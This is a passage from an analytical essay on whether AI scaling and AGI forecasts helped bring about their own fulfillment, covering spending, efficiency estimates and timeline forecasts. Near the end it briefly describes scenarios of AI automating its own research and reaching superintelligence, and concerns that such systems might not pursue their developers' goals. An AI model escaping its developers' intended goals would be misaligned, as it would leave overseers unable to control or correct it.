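The error lasted because each larger model did better than the last, which looked like support for the recipe. Nobody had trained a smaller model on more text with the same budget until DeepMind paid for the comparison. DeepMind could run this test because both methods used the same software, chips and benchmarks, and it already had Gopher to compare against. A laboratory with a fundamentally different approach would first have to build most of what it needed for such a test.

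Laboratories then began training smaller models on more text, a trend that Pearce and Song say the Chinchilla study started. Laboratories had wasted money because they believed in the old recipe, but their belief could not make it work better than the alternative.

### The build-out from 2023 to 2026

Spending rose to a different order of magnitude after ChatGPT. The Financial Times added up the capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta from 2023 to June 2026 and got $1.1 trillion, according to 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. The analyst Charles Fitzgerald tracks the same four companies. The figures below come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, or follow from his growth rates:

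| Period | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| All of 2024 | about $250 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | about $114 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than $210 billion |
| All of 2026 (company forecasts) | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for 2026. These totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud division, which rents computers to other companies, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in third-quarter spending.

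The companies have promised to spend much more. They and Oracle had disclosed over $3 trillion in future commitments by October 2026, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed over $800 billion, just under half of it for data center leases that had not yet started and that run for up to 30 years.

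Much of this money goes to chip makers. According to the news agency Xinhua, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year before, and about 93 percent of it came from data centers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending was therefore still accelerating after growth in computing power had slowed.

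The movement of researchers is harder to date. An estimated 70 percent of new AI doctorate holders go straight to industry, but that figure doesn't show when or why the share rose. When Google merged its laboratories, many researchers moved to language models at once without changing employers. For others, access to equipment is a reason to move. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American scientific society, says that universities are not developing the leading models because of their scale and cost. A new graduate who wants to work on such a model has to join a company, whether or not she thinks scaling is the best approach.

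### Customers' demand and bets on the future

A company may build a data center because customers are waiting for it, because it expects more customers later, or because it thinks a bigger training run will produce a much better model. Only the last reason depends directly on the scaling narrative. A company that expected models to stop improving might still build data centers to run existing ones.

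There is good evidence of real demand. By July 2026, cloud revenue was growing strongly at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. When Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, it attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late, which does not suggest a shortage of customers. Sutskever also says that companies have earmarked much of the money they raise for inference, or running finished models for users.

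But a company has to forecast even when it builds only for customers. Suppose customers' use of AI doubles every year and a data center takes two years to build. A company that starts building now will need four times its present capacity when the data center opens, so three-quarters of that capacity will serve demand that doesn't yet exist. Amazon told investors that its cloud division could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If growth is half that, some of its new data centers will open before customers need them.

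Meta's spending depends more on expectations. It has no established cloud business, although it says AI already helps it target advertisements. In October 2026 it told investors that its AI system Muse was very expensive to run, but that the company expected to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year and eventually highly profitable. Shareholders don't always accept such arguments. Meta's shares fell 8 percent after its July results, and one asset manager attributed the drop partly to the lack of a clear plan for renting out computing power.

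Investors' beliefs about AI create some of the demand. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest buyers of cloud computing, pay for part of it with investors' money. The Financial Times reported that the build-out depends partly on whether they can keep raising funds, according to an automated summary in 金融界's *美四大科技巨头，竞逐AI，合计承诺投入近2.4万亿美元* (2026). A cloud company can report this spending as customer revenue, even though the investors behind it may be betting on the next model. If those investors lost confidence, some of the demand would disappear.

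Predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, probably explain less of the spending than people often suppose. A March news report in Fortune (2025) said that such predictions "help justify" hundreds of billions of dollars for hardware and energy. But Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026. Their executives talked about customers, capacity and revenue. Executives may believe things they don't tell shareholders, but by 2026 they could justify the spending on more conventional grounds.

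The mix of forecasts and actual demand behind this spending appears to have changed over time. In 2020 there was almost no product to sell, so a laboratory that paid for a large model was acting on a forecast. By 2026, companies could point to paying users for much of what they built, but the 30-year leases and the spending on future models still depended on growth continuing. The four companies accepted a large drop in their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later.

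### Researchers who doubt the forecast

A forecast can direct research even if most of the people doing the research don't believe it. In 2025 AAAI published a survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers. Of those who answered a question about scaling up current AI approaches, 76 percent thought it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the question as being only about language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general.

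According to The Decoder, 67 percent of the survey's respondents came from universities and 53 percent from North America. Van der Weij, who summarized the survey on a discussion forum, puts the corporate share at 19 percent, or about 90 people, so the survey is weak evidence about what researchers at the leading companies think. Respondents also chose which subjects to answer questions on. Only 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body, for example, so the 76 percent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

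Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers moved to language models because they were convinced scale would lead to AGI. Papers on language models had multiplied at the major conferences by then, and some of the doubters probably wrote some of them. They could have had many other reasons, since language models were useful, easy to obtain and likely to interest reviewers and employers. A researcher can also expect larger models to keep improving without expecting them to reach AGI.

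In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI. Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers at the time. His skepticism did not stop the company from building language models, because other people controlled the budget. For a forecast to start to bring about its own result, only the people who decide where the money goes have to believe it. The rest of the field can follow for the sake of jobs, equipment or publications.

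### What models have achieved since

In early 2025, several critics thought scaling was reaching its limits. A February essay in Fortune (2025) argued that more compute and data no longer brought the large gains they once had. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Live Science that the gains since GPT-4, released in 2023, had been "incremental and expensive".

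Progress has since been much faster than those remarks suggested. When François Chollet and colleagues introduced the reasoning benchmark *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent. In November 2026 its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to the benchmark's organizers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

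These results refute the claim that AI had stopped making large advances. They don't settle whether the survey's respondents were wrong, because the models' gains did not come only from the scaling that the 2020 curve described. That curve described pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Laboratories have since put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and better algorithms have also made each unit of compute more productive.

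People often call this scaling too. Sutskever describes the shift to reinforcement learning as a move from one kind of scaling to another, but then says that he wouldn't even call it scaling, and that finding a new way to train models might be "just using your resources". If "scaling" means putting more compute and data into the 2020 recipe, the achievements of 2026 only partly support the forecast. If it includes any new method that uses a lot of compute, almost any success at a large laboratory will count as support.

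## How much of the progress came from scale

A company that believes in scaling buys chips and hires researchers to make better use of them. When its next model improves, the company may credit scale with gains that came mostly from the researchers. This matters for the third link between a forecast and its fulfillment, which is that the added resources produce the predicted results. If better methods produced most of the gains, the decisive resource may have been the researchers' labor, which could also have gone into another approach.

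### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same performance for less compute. Researchers combine it with the size of the training run in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations used in a training run. Efficiency is measured relative to an earlier date, so if today's methods need a tenth of the operations to reach the same score, efficiency has risen tenfold. A run with three times the operations and methods twice as efficient is equivalent to a run with the old methods and six times the operations.

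Because the two factors multiply, their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale:

compute's share of growth = log(compute growth) / [log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth)]

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. Effective compute then grows 24-fold, and compute accounts for 44 percent of the growth and efficiency for 56 percent. The fourfold figure is close to a 2024 estimate, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year. Using 4.1 instead of 4 gives the same rounded percentages.

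### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Nobody can observe efficiency directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 got 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 got 2.65. They then separated compute from efficiency:

1. Take a family of models that one developer trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Differences in ability within the family should come from compute.
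2. Measure how much ability extra compute buys. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units.
3. For the leading models of each period, subtract the ability that their compute explains. The remainder rose by about 0.30 units a year.
4. Convert the remainder back into compute. At the rate found in step 2, 0.30 units are worth about six times the compute.

The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so this method also attributes slightly more than half of the improvement to efficiency.

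Step 2 is the weak point, because Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The last column below assumes compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

| Family used in step 2 | Ability gained from ten times the compute | Implied efficiency growth per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 5-fold | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold | 50% |
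| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold | 32% |

With the statistical uncertainty included, efficiency could have grown anywhere from not at all to 50-fold a year. Compute would account for all of the progress if efficiency did not grow, and about a quarter of it if efficiency grew 50-fold a year.

Other estimates vary nearly as much. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold a year by measuring how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Matching an earlier model may be easier than surpassing the best one, because developers can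 copy what worked.

Progress on new abilities is also hard to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that if old methods could have reached a result only with an absurd amount of compute, the efficiency gain is astronomically large and means little. They therefore thought the 44-fold figure might greatly understate the progress in image recognition.

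### Data and labor inside the remainder

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic efficiency to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Both are remainders, so they include whatever the calculation leaves out.

For language models, much of the progress that scale doesn't explain came from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in network design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025. The early dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later datasets drew on the whole web, and for some of them researchers used a trained program to select the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han say a naive reading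 of their result is that better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

Some of this work takes many people. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) puts the revenue of two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI laboratories. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to grade the result, and Anthropic runs thousands of them. Investors who believed in large models provided most of the money for this labor, so the forecast probably helped produce the efficiency gains. But a chart of ability against training compute doesn't show how many people worked on the data.

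Making a larger model work also takes skill. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, disputes the common view that scaling is almost trivial. Its author admits, however, that much of the argument rests on experience and "vibes".

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026 he published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

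That is about 320 times the computation GPT-3 used in 2020, but reaching it in six years requires growth of only 2.6-fold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, compute's share of the combined growth would be about 35 percent, or less for models well under the limit. The comparison is rough because it starts from another company's model and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

The statement also covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting it, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in a forum discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 study, says the company's models are probably more efficient than its competitors', though he cannot see the competitors' figures (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*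 (2026)). Other laboratories may therefore depend more on compute.

Kaplan's comparison of loss with ability is stronger evidence. The ability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

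The original scaling law predicts pretraining loss, which hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3 while ability rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan attributes most of these differences to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the figures are evidence against the 2020 recipe as the source of these gains, but not against compute in general.

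Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it to run experiments and generate training data. Suppose a laboratory uses one-tenth of its chips for the final training run and the rest to test ideas. If the tests double the model's efficiency, the doubling counts as algorithmic progress in the standard calculation, even though finding it took nine-tenths of the chips. Counting only the compute used in single training runs can therefore understate how much hardware spending contributed to progress, though attributing the progress simply to scale understates the researchers' contribution.

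Kaplan published the figures in a debate about how to slow AI development safely. He was arguing against relying on one measure, which gave him a reason to stress how poorly training compute tracks ability. But he has no obvious reason to play down scaling laws, which made his reputation.

### Improvements that need scale to work

Compute and efficiency probably did not contribute to progress independently, although splitting progress between them suggests that they did. Gundlach and colleagues show why. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the innovations responsible.

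First they removed improvements one at a time from a small modern network and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all those tested cut it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 found by multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed under 100 even with published estimates for other innovations included.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared two network designs at different amounts of compute: the transformer, which has dominated language models since shortly after its introduction in 2017, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies a factor of 352. The change from the 2020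 scaling recipe to Chinchilla's adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and the change of recipe account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

If they are right, a laboratory that never increased its compute would have missed most of this progress. For runs of 10^16 operations, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement predicted by Moore's law. The 56 percent attributed to efficiency in the earlier example is therefore not the share of progress that would have happened without more compute.

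The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated from much smaller models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had also looked for gains that increase with scale and judged them negligible. But that conclusion came from the published results of many different models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared designs in controlled experiments.

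Their results also show that the rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers activate only part of the network for each token. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, but the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the dependence on scale with an extreme formula:

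ability = compute × (algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller)

If quality is 100 and compute is 10, ability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling quality changes nothing, while doubling compute raises ability to 20 × 20 = 400. Much of that gain comes from good algorithms that already existed but lacked enough compute, yet someone working under these conditions would conclude that only scale matters.

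The same paper suggests another explanation, which matters more for the question of self-fulfilling forecasts. Researchers may have found methods that favor large scale because the field was scaling. A laboratory that expects its next model to be ten times larger has good reason to drop an idea that helps only small models. If most laboratories do this, the surviving methods will need a lot of compute, and progress will seem to require it. If compute budgets had stayed constant, researchers might have found other methods that worked better at small scale. The experiments on LSTMs and transformers can't test this explanation, because they include only methods that somebody developed.

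The dependence on scale may matter less for year-to-year comparisons. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the 2026 methods do as well as the 2025 methods would with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a 2.5-fold gain. In this example, about three-quarters of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, doesn't depend on the larger run. Davidson wants companies to publish the real figures.

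### Hooker's case against bigger models

Sara Hooker, who proposed the hardware lottery, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her best-known examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) that Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard to show that these examples are not flukes, and found the same pattern systematically.

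Supporters of scaling reply that a small model can still take a lot of compute to train if its developers use far more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Llama needed about a fifth as much as Falcon, although it was 22 times smaller. BLOOM is even easier for a small model to beat, because its developers trained it on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of Chinchilla's ratio.

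This reply explains only part of Llama's success. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which uses only parameter and token counts, gives Falcon an avoidable loss of about 0.11 and Llama about 0.20, so Falcon should have won. The formula doesn't precisely predict benchmark scores, but Llama's win despite this gap suggests that Meta also had better data or methods. Hooker is right that those can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute.

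A small model can also learn from a larger one, a technique called distillation, so its success may depend on somebody else having scaled up first. If a large model takes 10^25 operations to train and then helps to train a small one that takes 10^24, the small model seems to need only a tenth of the compute. But a developer starting from nothing would have to train both. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason.

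Hooker's examples also compare newer small models with older large ones, and comparing models of similar age can give a different result. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, from a line of smaller models, was released in September 2026 and scored 177.4 on the company's internal index, while the larger Fable 5, released in June, scored 169.9. Fable 5.2 then scored 179.4. A few months of better methods made more difference than size did, but the larger model was still ahead when Anthropic applied recent methods to both lines.

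Kaplan's statement supports Hooker's claim that training compute is a poor guide to ability. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion in her title, because the companies that know most about these efficiency gains are still buying more compute.

### The record of 2026 and the missing comparison

Large neural networks kept improving quickly in 2026. The score of Anthropic's best public model on the company's index rose from 140.5 in February 2025 to 179.4 in November 2026, or about 1.9 points a month, compared with 1.3 a month between June 2024 and February 2025. An unreleased model had reached 186.3 by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found rapid gains in public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. Together with that year's mathematical results, these findings strongly support the absolute claim that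 companies can build better systems by continuing to invest in large networks.

The record doesn't show that scale was the main cause of the improvement. According to Kaplan, better algorithms contributed more than compute. Better data is hard to classify, since a supporter of scaling can count it as more data and a critic can count it as better method.

AI now does some of the research, which makes it even harder to assign credit. AP (2026), citing an outside assessment by METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's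 Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whose progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024. If AI assistance explains part of the acceleration, large models are helping to find the methods that improve their successors, and some of the gain from "algorithms" comes from earlier scaling.

None of this shows that scaling was better than the alternatives, because they didn't get the same amount of labor. Suppose two approaches start out equally good and have the same compute. Thousands of people work on the first, and its efficiency grows sixfold a year. A few dozen work on the second, and its efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year. After five years, the first is about 1,000 times more efficient than the second. If the second would also have grown sixfold a year with thousands of people, the whole gap comes from staffing.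 If it would have grown only 1.5-fold a year even with thousands of people, the first approach is far better. The results after five years are the same in both cases.

The comparison of LSTMs and transformers is closer to a fair test, because Gundlach and colleagues gave both designs similar compute and tuned the most important training setting for each. The transformer performed better, and its lead grew with scale, which is good evidence that researchers were right to prefer it for large language models. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings might narrow the gap.

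They also warn that a method could do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. A rival approach like this would fail the small experiments that usually decide whether it gets funding for a large one.

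## Predicted dates for human-level AI

Scaling laws give no dates, but since 2024 three widely read forecasts have named a year for AGI or something close to it.

### Three forecasts and their methods

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about 3.2-fold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He thought four years of progress had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4), and that four more would bring another jump of the same size. The growth in compute was well documented, but the comparison with schoolchildren, which he used to infer ability from compute, was only an impression. He also predicted that investment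 in AI could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which depends directly on what investors believe.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional company that automates its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, using extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, during 2027, AI takes over all of the company's coding and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The scenario has two endings, one in which companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

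The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. Their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. Kokotajlo's was already 2028 at publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his coauthor Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had put the move from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, the move would come between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent, which would give roughly August 2027 to December 2028.

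The group's predicted dates moved both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved their forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains the change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

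The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, was a much bigger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

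Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, which matches the 1.7-fold speedup they attribute to AI. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given a speedup that large by November a chance of less than 4 percent. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

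| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match METR's speedup | February 2027 |

These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on evidence about one company. If METR overestimated the speedup, several of these dates are too early.

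Compute does not seem to have grown as fast as *AI 2027* assumed. The scenario's leading model for late 2025 takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, at least 40 times as many as Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used. But Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speedup in research was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Who acted on the forecasts

The clearest effect on investors is the investment fund that Aschenbrenner started under the same name as his essays. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and that its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. But $1.5 billion is about 0.2 percent of what the four largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026. A fund that buys existing shares also doesn't pay for data centers, although higher share prices can make it easier for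 companies to raise money.

Investors also get forecasts from the companies. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. People read such filings when deciding whether to buy shares, so this forecast could bring in money directly, though how much it has brought in is unknown.

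There is good evidence that politicians paid attention to *AI 2027*, but less evidence that it changed policy. Vice President JD Vance said in a New York Times interview in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project website. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China had recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a government project, and some commentators suspected that he had influenced the recommendation, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that he did.

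Forecasts have also affected where some people work. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years up to 2026 that proved fairly accurate, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because it might arrive soon. It mostly steers people toward reducing the risks from AGI. These examples don't show how many researchers joined a laboratory because of a predicted date.

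*AI 2027* notes on its opening page that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might fail. An internal goal can organize a company's work much as the chip industry's roadmap did, but nothing indicates that Altman took the date from outside forecasters. The influence may have run mostly from the companies' plans to the public forecasts.

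### A review that treats forecasts as influences

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a US research organization. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it. The review says that forecasts help shape what they predict, which it calls an "often-overlooked feature" of forecasts. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Both can also provoke regulation that changes the outcome.

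Sarma and colleagues don't think this is always harmful. A shared date can help people coordinate safety research and infrastructure, as Moore's law helped chip makers. But they warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can all make the same mistake. The reaction to METR's report is a possible example. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent people who revised their expectations within days of the report. Someone who saw only the new dates could take them for independent agreement.

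The review gives little evidence that forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. Its only worked example is Moore's law, and it doesn't estimate how much any AGI forecast has changed spending or hiring. It also rates capital investment as a highly robust signal that the industry expects progress soon. But if optimistic forecasts drive funding, as the review says elsewhere, then a rise in funding results partly from earlier forecasts and isn't fully independent evidence for them.

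Its recommendations are more useful than its evidence on this point:

- Planners should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and should not build a plan around one date. The review considers specific dates unreliable. The survey it cites gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.
- Governments should agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.
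- Forecasters should say how their dates would change under different policies and levels of investment.
- Funders should support a wider range of methods, and independent teams should test influential models. Forecasting institutions should be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.
- Outside organizations should keep testing what AI can do, and laboratories should track how much of their research it performs.

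AI may soon reach the proposed threshold for automated research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

### How far belief can move a date

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and someone influential predicts 2028. Believers spend more and work faster, which closes a fraction *f* of the 12-year gap:

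arrival = 2040 − *f* × (2040 − 2028)

| Response to the forecast | *f* | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore it | 0 | 2040 |
| People speed up somewhat | 0.3 | about 2036 |
| Belief closes the whole gap | 1 | 2028 |
| People take it as a warning and hold back | −0.2 | about 2042 |

With *f* at 0.3, the forecast brings AGI forward by 3.6 years but is still wrong by more than eight. It comes true only if *f* reaches 1. If the forecast came out in 2024, research would then have to go four times as fast to fit 16 years of progress into four. With *f* at 0.3, as in the second row, the same progress takes 12.4 years, which requires a speedup of only about 30 percent.

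The accuracy of a predicted date does not show whether the prediction influenced when AGI arrived. Someone looking back from 2036 would see a failed prediction and might wrongly assume it had no influence. If AGI arrived in 2028 as predicted, the formula would allow two explanations: belief closed the whole gap, or AGI would have arrived then anyway.

The model also treats *f* as a fixed number. In practice, fewer people may believe a very early date, and *f* may depend on whether chips and electricity are available. More money can't shorten every step, since building a factory or completing a long training run takes a minimum amount of time.

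### Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

The formula doesn't work for the case that most worries people who publish warnings. If AGI would arrive in 2028 even without a forecast, there is no gap to close, so no value of *f* can change the date. The effect of restraint has to be added as a separate delay. If the warning leads companies to hold back for two years, AGI arrives in 2030 and a forecast that would have been right becomes wrong, which makes it fully self-defeating. In the table's last row, the warning also causes a delay, but the 2028 forecast would have been wrong anyway.

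Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, preferably through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. The group had already published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for slower development, in July 2026 and proposals for US regulation in August.

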